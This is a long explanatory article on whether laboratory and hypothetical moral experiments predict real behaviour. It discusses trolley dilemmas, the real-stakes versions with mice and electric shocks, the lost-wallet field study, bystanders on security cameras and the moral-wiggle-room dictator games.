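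| Game | What the better outcome required | Share who refused | Correlation with trolley choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Abandoning one patient to save three | 22% | |
| Bribe | Paying someone €2 so that they would trigger a larger donation | 20% | 0.05 |
| Group donation | Giving up a symbolic vote for a donation that others had already cancelled, so that an outsider got €2 | 32% | 0.05 |
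| Traffic lights | Walking a figure through red lights to save one's own money | 37% | 0.03 |
| Lying | Telling a lie that cost another participant €2, to trigger a €15 donation | 39% | 0.16 |
| Statement | Anonymously declaring support for destroying the environment, to trigger a €15 donation | 44% | 0.06 |

Someone who refused to redirect the trolley donation was hardly more likely than anyone else to refuse a bribe or a lie. Choices in the other games predicted each other hardly any better, with no correlation above 0.2. Just over 10% of people never refused, compared with about 9% expected if the six choices were unrelated.

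Noise does not convincingly explain the correlation of 0.05 with the bribe game. Participants also answered the traditional train-track question a week before or after the donation version, and the two answers correlated at 0.50, which can serve as a rough estimate of the reliability of a trolley choice. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 with the bribe game would appear as 0.05 only if the bribe game's own reliability were 0.02, meaning that people's choices in it were almost pure chance.

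Bénabou and colleagues also checked for confusion. They gave 122 other people versions of the games in which the better outcome required nothing objectionable, and in each game between 88% and 96% chose it. Excluding people who answered unusually fast or failed comprehension questions did not change the main results. The researchers suggest that small cues could sway people because they had no firm view about what they should prefer in these conflicts, which would mean they had no stable disposition that noise could hide.

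The other session had games in which people weighed their own money against someone else's, and here they were much more consistent. The amount people gave to charity in a dictator game correlated with their choices in all the other games, at between 0.20 and 0.65. The highest correlation was, unsurprisingly, with a version of the same game in which they took money from the charity. But the amount they gave also correlated at 0.40 with contributions to a common pot, and at between 0.3 and 0.4 with how much they returned to somebody who had trusted them with money. The consistency remained when the researchers reduced each choice to one of two categories, as in the trolley game.

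These results support the idea that people have a disposition to be generous, but count against a single moral disposition that also governs lying, bribery and sacrifice. People who refused to redirect the trolley donation gave an average of €6.50 out of €20 in the dictator game, and those who redirected it gave only 13 cents more. A researcher therefore can't use trolley answers to identify who is more generous, or even who will refuse to lie for a good cause.

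People may give consistently across these games for different reasons. In 2004 Camerer and Ernst Fehr described dictator games as a way to measure pure altruism. Camerer later wrote, in a passage that Al-Ubaydli and List quote, that people could also be giving because they want to feel good about it or appear to have good "manners". Someone with good manners might share in every game but keep the money when there is no obvious request to share. All the games were clear-cut, so correlations between them can't rule out this explanation. Researchers have to compare behaviour in the games with behaviour elsewhere, as some have done by linking cheating in the laboratory to misconduct outside it.

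### Why noise cannot explain a lower level

Errors that make some people look too generous and others too mean will make a ranking of individuals less accurate, but they cancel out in the average. If players in a dictator game give 28% of the money on average and a comparable group gives 10% in the field, collecting more choices per person would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't close it.

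Yes-or-no choices are a partial exception, because random slips push the proportion choosing each option towards half. If 90% of people intend to share and one choice in ten is a slip, 82% will share. But that slip rate is far too low to explain the drop to zero in Winking and Mizer's field experiment.

Defenders have to attribute a drop like that to real differences between the settings, as Camerer does when he contrasts a windfall with earned income. They could then try to predict the level of the behaviour outside the laboratory by adjusting for each difference. But *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* points out that varying how closely people feel watched in the laboratory doesn't reveal how closely they feel watched elsewhere.

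## The case that the gap can run in either direction

If Levitt and List are right, laboratory results usually overstate how well people behave elsewhere. A third view is that they could also understate it, because a simplified test removes reasons for acting well as well as excuses for acting badly. A dictator in a laboratory can't say they didn't notice the other player, but that player is an anonymous stranger with no particular claim to the money. Someone who would keep $10 in those circumstances might still return $10 that a neighbour had dropped. On this view, the direction of the gap between behaviour in an experiment and in ordinary life depends on whether the missing reasons or the missing excuses are stronger.

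### Trolley problems and the rest of moral life

Sacrificial dilemmas leave out a great deal. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted at least 136 behavioural science papers from 2000 to 2012 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported new experiments with them. They object to the fanciful settings, which they think change how people decide, but not to studying choices between lives.

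Some people find trolley problems funny. When Bauman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates, 63% said they had laughed at least a little at the footbridge version and 33% at the side-track version. People who are amused may not be taking the deaths seriously. Bauman and colleagues also cite research in which people gave less to charity when they saw pictures of happy children than when they saw sad ones. If amusement dulls compassion in a similar way, answers to trolley problems will understate how much people would care about real victims. But the survey measured only laughter, so it can't show that laughing changed anyone's answer.

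Many people also don't believe the story. Students ask whether a man's body could really stop a train, or why the workers can't step off the track. In two studies by Joshua Greene and colleagues, about 5% and 12% of participants said they couldn't take the description seriously. The researchers excluded them, but doubts about whether the sacrifice would work still affected the remaining participants' choices. Some people may therefore refuse to push the man because they doubt his body would stop the train.

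Bauman and colleagues also looked at how people react to disagreement. People usually feel uncomfortable around those who reject their strong moral convictions. Most participants found the trolley problems fairly unrealistic, and among them, conviction had no significant link with discomfort about people who answered differently. The link did appear among the minority who found the problems more realistic. Those people may have differed from the majority in other ways, but the result suggests that a trolley question can fail to produce a reaction that is common elsewhere. Bauman and colleagues conclude that such dilemmas may understate some psychological processes and overstate others, and that nobody can tell how much this matters without data from more varied scenarios.

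Demaree-Cotton and Kahane likewise warn against assuming that sacrificial dilemmas are typical. Psychologists designed many of them to pit an emotional aversion to harming someone against reasoning about the best outcome. A hospital director who has one liver for two dying boys faces a different conflict, in which the same value supports saving either boy. A yes-or-no question can also make people who refuse to sacrifice one person look less caring than they are, because it gives them no chance to look for another way to save the five.

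In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kahane writes that willingness to push someone off a bridge reveals little or nothing about willingness to give up one's own income for others. He says that Conway, who defends research on dilemmas, accepts this. Conway adds that a person's answer to a single dilemma often shows little about how they reached it. He recommends looking at patterns across many dilemmas, including some in which harming someone doesn't produce the best outcome.

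### Adding detail to a dilemma

If the missing detail matters, restoring some of it should change people's choices. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, gave people trolley and footbridge problems with either complete or partial information about the sacrifice and its consequences. With complete information, more people chose to sacrifice one person, and people decided faster, according to the summary in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024). With partial information, people took especially long to choose the sacrifice when it involved personal contact, according to the Psychonomic Society's *when more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*. Körner and colleagues (2019) also found more support for sacrifice when the information made the action seem plausible.

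*Being blind* reports a similar experiment with 334 psychology students in Montpellier. Some read a short story before each of three dilemmas. The footbridge story explained that pushing the stranger was the only way to save the five workers, and that it would work. The other students saw only the questions, which asked how appropriate it would be to push the stranger and whether they would do it. The story made students more willing to push but did not change their judgements of whether pushing was appropriate. Part of the effect seemed to occur because the story made the action more plausible.

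Other details can have the opposite effect. *Being blind* notes that personal information about the victim, such as their age or how close they are to the participant, may make people less willing to sacrifice them. Participants' choices therefore depend on which details the researcher includes, and no version of the dilemma is neutral, because every version includes some.

People disagree about whether the sacrifice is right, so these experiments don't show that detail makes people more moral. The stories also made the dilemmas less ambiguous, because people learned from them that the sacrifice would work. People seldom have that assurance in a real emergency, so answers to a standard trolley question may overstate how many would sacrifice someone in that situation.

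### Lost wallets in 40 countries

Better evidence of people behaving well comes from ordinary life, where they didn't know they were being studied. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes how research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at places such as banks, museums, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities. The assistant told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers waited 100 days to see whether anyone emailed the owner.

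Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. They reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries, although overall rates ranged from 14% to 76%. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the US results.

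| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets reported, three countries combined | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| Public's average forecast, US | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Economists' average forecast, US | 69% | 69% | 66% |

The public expected the rate to fall by 18 percentage points between the empty wallet and the fullest one, and the economists expected it to fall by 3. In the three countries combined, it rose by 26 points. Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists predicted it would rise as the amount increased. The forecasters also seem to have been far too optimistic about empty wallets.

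Cohn and colleagues explain the result with a model in which employees weigh the money they could keep and the effort of writing an email against concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. As a made-up example, suppose an employee would pay $7 to avoid writing the email, and the key is worth $20 to the owner. The employee cares as much about the owner losing a dollar as about losing 30 cents themselves, and would pay 90 cents per dollar in the wallet to avoid feeling like a thief.

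| Money in wallet | Gain from doing nothing | Concern for owner | Dislike of feeling like a thief | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7 | $6 | $0 | Ignore |
| $10 | $17 | $9 | $9 | Report |
| $100 | $107 | $36 | $90 | Report |

Each extra dollar increases the temptation to keep the money by $1 and the reasons to report the wallet by $1.20. If the employee didn't fear feeling like a thief, they would keep the money in both cases, roughly as the public expected.

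Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key, which was useful only to the owner. Survey respondents said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but whether it held a key made no reliable difference to that feeling. Security cameras and onlookers did not explain the effect of money, and employees returned more than 98% of the cash in the wallets the researchers collected.

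However, the study compares behaviour with forecasts of other people's behaviour, not with answers to a clear-cut test, so it can't show that such a test would have understated honesty. If the researchers had asked employees whether they would return a wallet, more than 72% might have said yes. The results are stronger evidence about how the size of the sum affects behaviour. In the dictator games that Levitt and List cite, larger sums either reduced the share people gave away or made no noticeable difference, but in this study a larger sum made people more honest.

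The situation was also fairly clear, since one employee had the wallet, the owner's address and a direct request for help. Scientific American notes that the study doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find on the street. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that the person handing in the wallet may have encouraged honesty by visibly not having kept it. The money may also have been a moral cue, since an employee could forget about an empty card case but would be unlikely to overlook $94. If so, the result also fits the view that ambiguity lowers moral behaviour.

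### Fights on security cameras

The evidence on bystanders is similarly complicated. In 1964 newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese for half an hour without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. John Darley and Bibb Latané then staged emergencies and found that each person was less likely to help when others were present. They attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander feels less obliged to act because others could. Many people concluded that a victim in a crowd would probably get no help.

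Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be Helped?*, checked this against 219 security camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Intervening meant trying to calm somebody down, blocking or pulling away an aggressor, or comforting or helping a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average 3.8 of about 16 bystanders did. With each additional bystander, the odds that somebody would intervene rose by about 10%.

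Earlier estimates were lower. Case files from the 1980s recorded a bystander trying to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, and observers in bars saw attempts to calm a fight in 26% to 40%. A later study of police files found intervention in 74%. A gesture such as a hand on someone's shoulder can easily be left out of written records or go unnoticed in a crowded bar, which probably explains part of the difference.

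The recordings don't contradict Darley and Latané's experiments. Dividing the average number of interveners by the average number of bystanders suggests that more than three-quarters of bystanders did not step in. If 16 people decide independently, each needs only about a 14% chance of acting for somebody to act 91% of the time. Philpot and colleagues showed that a victim can usually expect help even if most bystanders do nothing, but they say they did not test whether individuals are less likely to help in a group.

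The experiments may still have left out a reason to help. They typically placed a participant with one or a few other bystanders, often actors told not to intervene. On a real street, one person who steps forward may encourage others. But in the camera study, the researchers counted everyone except the two main parties as a bystander, so some of those who intervened may have been friends of the people involved. And the cameras covered city-centre nightlife areas, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

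A fight is also an obvious moral cue. People in the recordings may have been unsure who ought to act, but they would seldom have doubted that something was wrong. A meta-analysis that Philpot and colleagues cite found that the presence of other bystanders discouraged helping less when a situation seemed dangerous. Staged emergencies with unclear signs are a better test of what people do when they aren't sure anything is wrong.

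### Does the view predict anything?

A theory that allows the gap to run in either direction could explain any result. If people behave better outside the laboratory, we can say the test removed reasons for acting morally, and if they behave worse, we can say it removed excuses. The theory is useful only if it predicts the direction in advance.

Researchers could test this by collecting, say, 40 pairs of clear-cut tests and real situations. Judges who did not know the results would rate what each test leaves out, both reasons to act morally (such as a named victim, a direct request for help or a professional duty) and excuses not to (such as doubt about the harm, a chance to walk away or someone else to blame). If the third view is right, people should behave better in the real situation than in the test when the judges rate the missing reasons as stronger, and worse when they rate the missing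 excuses as stronger. If tests generally overstate how morally people behave, people should behave worse in the real situation in both groups of pairs. If the ratings don't predict the direction at all, the third view isn't much use, even if some gaps do run each way.

The views also differ on the effect of higher stakes. Levitt and List generally expect money to outweigh morality more as the stakes rise, so the more money a real decision involves, the more a small-stakes test should overstate how morally people will act. On the third view, the effect depends on whose money it is. Larger sums should make people less willing to share a windfall, but more reluctant to keep something that belongs to someone else.

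The wallet results fit the second half of that prediction, but they can't count as a fresh test because the prediction was partly based on them. An employer could run a fresh test by overpaying some temporary workers by $10 or $100, and giving others a bonus of the same size with an invitation to share it with a colleague. The payslip would have to list the extra money clearly, because otherwise workers might notice $100 more often than $10. If the larger sum made workers keep more of the money in both cases, that would support Levitt and List's general expectation. If it made them more likely to return the overpayment but less generous with the bonus, that would support the third view, although Levitt and List allow for exceptions.

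## Do answers to hypothetical dilemmas match choices with real consequences?

People's answers to a trolley problem on paper may differ from what they would do if the harm were real. Several research teams have tested this by staging dilemmas with small but real stakes. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues had participants choose between earning money and sparing another person electric shocks. Participants were more willing to harm someone for profit when the choice was real than when they imagined it, as Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) report in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*.

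That result is consistent with the criticism that clear-cut tests overstate how morally people behave, because hurting someone for money is plainly the selfish option. In a sacrificial dilemma, where neither option is clearly the moral one, a similar gap would show only that people choose differently when the consequences are real, not that they behave less morally.

### A quiz show with real losses

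Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, turned the trolley problem into a quiz at the University of Leicester. They tested 202 people in groups of 35 to 40. About 60% of them answered general knowledge questions, while the rest watched on their screens. Players who got at least 15 of the 20 questions right stood to win £10 or more. The quiz stopped once six players had done so. A message then told some of the other participants that the experimenter was about to knock out five of the six, who would each lose £10. These participants could save the five by pressing a button, but the experimenter would then knock out the sixth player instead.

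Of the 58 people who had this choice, 45 (78%) pressed the button. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. Other participants only judged whether the person with the button should press it, and 57% favoured pressing, excluding those who chose the midpoint of the scale. On average, both groups rated pressing as slightly more wrong than right. Many people therefore seem to have pressed the button without being convinced it was right, although some may have thought that morality wasn't all that mattered.

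Gold and colleagues had also described a similar quiz in an online survey, where respondents tended to think that an audience member had a stronger case for pressing the button than a contestant. In the real quiz, these judgements were reversed, and role made almost no difference to behaviour, with 79% of contestants and 77% of audience members pressing. The survey therefore failed to predict how role would affect people's choices, though with only 58 people choosing, a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

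The same researchers later compared different kinds of trolley problem with real money at stake (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015, *Do as I say, don't do as I do*). People's moral judgements depended on how the harm came about, but those differences did not lead to different decisions.

### Six mice and a button

Losing £10 is a much less serious harm than being hit by a tram. Bostyn and colleagues wanted participants to face their victims and believe they were about to cause physical pain. They used mice because human victims would have had to consent, whereas the people on the tracks in a trolley problem have not consented.

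208 students at Ghent University completed an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical dilemmas, rating how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several, from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate). One or two weeks later they came to the laboratory one at a time, and 192 of them went through with the experiment. Each student saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the room without speaking. The machine never delivered a shock.

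Another 83 students from the same pool answered the questionnaire and then read a description of the mice, the machine and the timer. They said whether they would press the button.

| | Real version | Imagined version |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Pressed, or said they would | 84% | 66% |
| Link with questionnaire (odds ratio per point) | 1.35 | 2.14 |

Students who only imagined the mice were about twice as likely as those in the real version not to press the button to spare the five, and that difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). The questionnaire predicted what students said they would do with imaginary mice. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, which would raise a 66% probability to about 81%. In the real version, one more point would raise an 84% probability only to about 88%, and a link that weak could easily have arisen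 by chance.

Personality did not predict the real choice either. Students with more psychopathic traits and those who enjoy thinking hard had been more willing to accept sacrifice on the questionnaire, but neither trait predicted who would press. However, students who had approved of sacrifice on the questionnaire reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision with the real mice, and when they pressed, they did so sooner.

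The rise in pressing fits poorly with Joshua Greene's influential theory that people avoid harming someone because of emotion and favour the larger number when they deliberate. If so, live animals should have made students more reluctant to press. Bostyn and colleagues suggest instead that people may misjudge how they would act in an unfamiliar situation, or may use hypothetical answers to look principled.

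Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, suggest a simpler explanation. Students may have weighed the mice in the same way in both versions, but been readier to press the button when it was in front of them. This shift would throw off predictions of how many students press the button without changing how individuals rank, so it would explain the difference between 66% and 84% but not the weaker link with the questionnaire.

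Studies in virtual reality, where participants act inside a simulated scene, have also found people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than they are in written dilemmas. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* points out that researchers can simulate deadly accidents that would be unethical to stage for real. But participants presumably know that nobody will die, so these studies make a dilemma more vivid without making its consequences real.

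### Objections to the mouse experiment

*Psychological Science*, which had published the experiment, ran four critical commentaries in 2019, together with a reply by Bostyn and Roets (2019), *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*

Evans and Brandt pointed out that Bostyn and colleagues had found a significant link with the questionnaire in one group but not in the other, without testing whether the two links differed. When they ran that test, the difference was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted this and said that the experiment was far too small for such a comparison, with less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

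They maintained, however, that the group with real mice was large enough by itself, with at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the imagined one. The published result looks less precise than that. Its test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both 1 (no link) and the 2.14 from the imagined version. The experiment therefore can't show whether the questionnaire is useless for predicting real choices or predicts them about as well as imagined ones.

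In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford worried that the deception had made students suspicious. Students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely certain, and only 4 of those said they had not felt uncomfortable. Bostyn and Roets replied that suspicion depends on how believable a set-up is, not on whether the researchers are lying, and that excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results.

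This deals with the students who saw through the experiment, but less well with the others. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the machine is a prop may press more readily than someone who expects a mouse to suffer. But students gave their ratings in the debriefing where they learned that there had been no shocks, so hindsight may have inflated the doubts they reported.

Colman and colleagues also objected that the questionnaire asked whether sacrificing someone was appropriate, whereas the researchers recorded what students did in the laboratory. The Leicester quiz shows how much such judgments and actions can differ. Colman and colleagues also pointed out that most of the questionnaire's dilemmas involved harming a person directly, while the button only redirected a shock. Bostyn and colleagues had anticipated this second objection. They argued that such a mismatch couldn't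 explain their result, because the same questionnaire did predict choices about imaginary mice. Their argument would be more convincing if they had shown that the questionnaire's link with imaginary choices was really stronger than its link with real ones.

Researchers also disputed which study first gave trolley problems real consequences. *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014) compared British and Chinese participants whose choices affected how many meals children received. Bostyn and Roets replied that the children ended up with extra meals whatever the participants chose, so the participants were withholding a benefit from someone far away. They think people may treat this differently from hurting a victim in the same room.

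Plunkett and Greene reanalysed the questionnaire, in which students had also rated how appropriate it would be to do nothing. Subtracting one rating from the other gave a score that did predict the real choice, though the result was only marginally significant. Bostyn and Roets consider the score unsound. For example, a student who finds both options acceptable can get the same score as one who finds both appalling. They add that even if a small link exists, hypothetical answers have little value for predicting behaviour.

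Plunkett and Greene also object that researchers mostly use trolley problems to find out why people accept one sacrifice and reject another, such as diverting the trolley but not pushing the man, rather than who is more willing to sacrifice. This amounts to defending effect predictions and giving up on rank predictions. The mouse experiment couldn't test that defence because every student faced the same two cages.

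Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas as a way to study how people judge others who make such choices. They argued that few people ever have to make one themselves, but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed. This is a good reason to keep using the dilemmas, but it doesn't show whether the answers predict what people will do.

Bostyn and a larger team published a replication of the mouse experiment in *Collabra: Psychology* in 2025. Dickinson (2026) cites it in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* when describing the results of this line of research as mixed.

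### Shocking people instead of mice

Bostyn's team then ran the experiment with human victims and real shocks. An early version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), covered 438 participants. The team added a second study before the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the paper in 2025 as *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. The latest preprint covers 794 participants.

Participants first answered a set of traditional dilemmas. In one, a general must decide whether to bomb a terrorist hideout when the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later, each participant entered a room where three confederates, people working with the researchers, sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe electric shock unless the participant chose to have the third one shocked instead. Some participants could do this from a distance. Others had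 to walk over to the third person, make eye contact and push a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

This time the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices, but not strongly. The prediction was moderate according to the paper's abstract, whereas Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Neither description includes a number, and the difference between them matters. Suppose half of the participants redirect the shock, and researchers split the whole sample into two equal groups by how much they approved of sacrifice in their hypothetical answers. With a correlation of 0.3, which psychologists often call moderate, 65% of the more approving group would redirect the shock, compared with 35% of the other group. With a correlation of 0.1, the figures would be 55% and 45%, which would be little help in predicting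 what a particular person will do.

Having to approach the victim made no significant difference, which is surprising because people in Awad and colleagues' survey were much more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man. This result and the Leicester results suggest that one of the best-known effects in trolley research may not carry over to real choices. But the comparison is loose, because pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much milder than throwing them off a bridge. The man on the bridge is also used to stop the trolley, whereas the third person in the laboratory is not used in this way.

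After choosing, participants watched the confederates receive the shocks, and then faced the same choice again. In the first study, 35% switched. According to Bostyn, people's first choice did not predict their second. Two unrelated choices can still match about two-thirds of the time. If 77% of people choose the more popular option each time, about 35% will switch.

Most participants who switched their choice between rounds wanted to spread the pain more evenly, so random carelessness is not the main explanation. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." A person who cares about fairness over time can be consistent and still choose differently in each round. Trolley problems on paper can't reveal this, because the people on the tracks have no history with the person at the lever.

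Participants also gave reasons that fit neither a rule against harming people nor a wish to minimise harm. Some thought being shocked alone was worse than being shocked alongside other people. Others did not want to be responsible for picking a victim, so they left the outcome to where people happened to be sitting. Two people can therefore give the same answer to a hypothetical dilemma for different reasons, then choose differently when a detail of the real situation matters to only one of them.

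Suspicion is less of a problem here than in the mouse experiment, at least in the second round, because the shocks were real and participants saw them happen. But the victims were volunteers, and Bostyn and colleagues had themselves argued in 2018 that using people who consent would distort a basic premise of the trolley problem. Participants may well have found it easier to redirect a shock to someone who had agreed to the risk.

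### Old answers and one-dollar stakes

After only two weeks, participants may remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. Dickinson avoided this problem by recruiting 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. He recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

In Dickinson's Payoff-Trolley game, the trolley destroys money instead of people. Each participant received $2 for taking part and could get a $1 bonus. They saw pictures of a trolley heading down a track and could do nothing or pull a lever to divert it to a side track. Each money bag on the tracks stood for another participant's bonus, and the 15 scenarios had zero, one, three or five bags on each track. Dickinson then randomly selected a group of participants, one scenario and one person in the group to make the decision. That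 person's own bonus was not at risk.

Some of these scenarios are not dilemmas. If there are five bags on the main track and none on the side track, pulling the lever saves five people's bonuses and costs nobody anything. Dickinson included them to identify choices that are hard to defend on any moral view. The table shows how much more likely people were to behave a certain way with real bonuses if they had behaved the corresponding way with imaginary lives. Dickinson adjusted these figures for age, sex, sleepiness, generosity and reasoning test scores.

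| Behaviour in the real game | Increase in probability | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Let the trolley destroy the larger number at least once | 18 points | 0.035 |
| Pulled the lever at least once when this saved no bonuses overall | 13 points | 0.072 |
| Pulled the lever at least once when this destroyed more bonuses | 5 points | Not significant |
| Chose the smaller loss in all 12 scenarios with unequal numbers | 13 points | 0.003 |
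| Chose the smaller loss in all 6 of those with bags on both tracks | 7 points | 0.058 |

Dickinson had predicted the direction of these links, so he used one-tailed tests, which look for a link in that direction only. With the more common two-tailed test, only the link across all 12 unequal scenarios would be significant at the usual 5% level. The 18-point figure is also uncertain because Dickinson's percentages imply that only 14 of the 301 people ever let the trolley destroy the larger number.

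The six scenarios with bags on both tracks are the closest to a real trolley problem, and people's earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted little about their choices in them. This may be partly because about 87% of people chose the smaller loss in all six, which left little variation to predict. The link was clearest when Dickinson also counted the scenarios in which one track was empty. Choosing correctly in those depends more on attention than on views about sacrifice, so the link may partly reflect how carefully people read.

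Results from the reasoning test support the same conclusion. The test has six questions with tempting wrong answers, and people who did well on it were less likely to make indefensible choices and more likely to choose the smaller loss throughout. Dickinson controlled for these scores when he tested whether the earlier hypothetical answers predicted real choices, so they can't account for the whole link, but six questions are an imperfect measure of how carefully somebody reads. Oddly, people with high scores had been less likely to choose the smaller loss consistently when the lives were imaginary. A prediction based on those hypothetical answers would therefore have wrongly expected careful reasoners to choose the smaller loss less consistently when the consequences were real.

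Participants had little reason to agonise over these choices, because they could destroy at most five $1 bonuses belonging to strangers who would never know who had done it. Dickinson calls for the game to be repeated with different stakes. The pictures also mistakenly labelled each bag as $5, but the instructions gave the right amount, and he doubts that the error affected anyone's choice. Even so, a link detectable after four or five years is hard to explain by people remembering their earlier answers, and it is evidence against the idea that hypothetical answers are meaningless.

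### Real stakes, but no ambiguity

Hypothetical answers seem to predict real choices best when the real choice closely resembles the question. Answers to the train-track question matched choices in Bénabou and colleagues' donation version of it fairly well. The links look weaker in Bostyn's experiment with shocks and Dickinson's with money bags, which differed more from the original questions. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence on predicting behaviour "rather mixed", though noise in single choices may make the links look weaker than they are. Still, these results don't justify using someone's trolley answers to decide whether to trust them with a real decision about who gets hurt.

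In the mouse experiment, a larger share of people sacrificed the one mouse than said they would, but Bénabou and colleagues found no detectable difference between real and hypothetical donations. It would be rash to apply a standard correction to trolley surveys based on the mouse experiment.

In all these sacrificial experiments, the researchers made the moral choice as plain as it is on paper. The message in the Leicester quiz set out who would lose money in either case, and Dickinson's participants could count the bags. In Ghent, an experimenter told students that they would have to make a real-life ethical decision before they entered the room with the mice. The students' doubts about the shock, which the researchers had not intended, were probably the closest these experiments came to ambiguity. A student who pressed the button within seconds might never notice the same trade-off in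 a hospital budget, where nobody points it out and the one patient who loses out appears only as a line in a spreadsheet.

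## What happens to moral behaviour when ambiguity is added to an experiment

Researchers can test how ambiguity affects moral behaviour by rerunning a clear-cut experiment with some of the information missing. Dana, Weber and Kuang did this with a two-option dictator game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). Generous choices became much less common, even though dictators could get the missing information for free.

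### One free click

Option A paid the dictator $6 and option B paid $5. In the open version, dictators knew that A paid the other player $1 and B paid the other player $5. In the hidden version, there was an even chance that the other player's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out which payments applied.

| | Dictator gets | Other player gets if interests conflict | Other player gets if interests align |
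|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of dictators chose B in the open version. In the hidden version, 44% never clicked, and 86% of those chose A. Among dictators in the hidden version whose interests conflicted with the other player's, whether or not they knew it, only 37% chose B.

Anyone who cares how much the other player gets has a good reason to click. A dictator who looks and then picks the better option for the other player guarantees that player $5, and earns $5.50 on average because A is the better option half the time. A dictator who takes A without looking earns $6 and leaves the other player with $3 on average. Looking and then choosing the better option for the other player therefore costs the dictator 50 cents on average and gains the other player $2. The ratio is the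 same in the open version, where giving up $1 gains the other player $4, so people who chose B there only because they cared about the other player's money should have clicked. As Spiekermann points out, the results contradict theories in which people care only about how the money is divided.

Dana and colleagues also tested two other kinds of ambiguity. In one version, a computer chose at random if the dictator took too long, and the other player never learned who had chosen. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that 7 out of 29 dictators let the time run out, although they had plenty of it. Of the 22 who did choose, 12 took the $6. Including the computer's choices, 59% of the outcomes were unfair, compared with 26% in the open version. Some of this difference was due to chance, since the 59% implies that the computer picked the unfair option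 in five cases out of seven.

In the last version, several dictators chose separately, and the other player received the fair payment if at least one of them chose it. Fair choices again became significantly less common. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) argue in *What's moral wiggle room?* that this version doesn't hide anyone's behaviour, because an unfair outcome reveals that every dictator chose it. They think diffusion of responsibility is a likelier explanation, as in the experiments on bystanders. In all three versions, though, any dictator who wanted a fair outcome could have made sure of it.

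### The replication record

The experiments were small. Judging by the percentages, only 16 dictators had conflicting interests in the hidden version. Some people may also have skipped the button because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment.

In a comment with the same main title, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) dealt with the second problem by using paper folders. Dictators had to open either a folder that revealed the other player's payments or one that did not, so both choices took the same effort. They then took their money from an envelope, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Fair choices fell from 78% in the open version to 22% in the hidden version with conflicting interests, and 53% of dictators in the hidden version chose not to see the other player's payments.

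However, this experiment was even smaller. The percentages imply nine dictators in each of the two groups, and the reported p-value of 0.028 matches a one-tailed test on those numbers. A two-tailed test gives about 0.057. The result supports the original finding but would not be convincing by itself.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, provides much stronger evidence. It covers wilful ignorance, the avoidance of easily obtained information about how one's choice affects others. On average, 40% of participants stayed ignorant, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had the information. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu gives the rates of altruistic choice as 55% with open payoffs and 39% with hidden ones.

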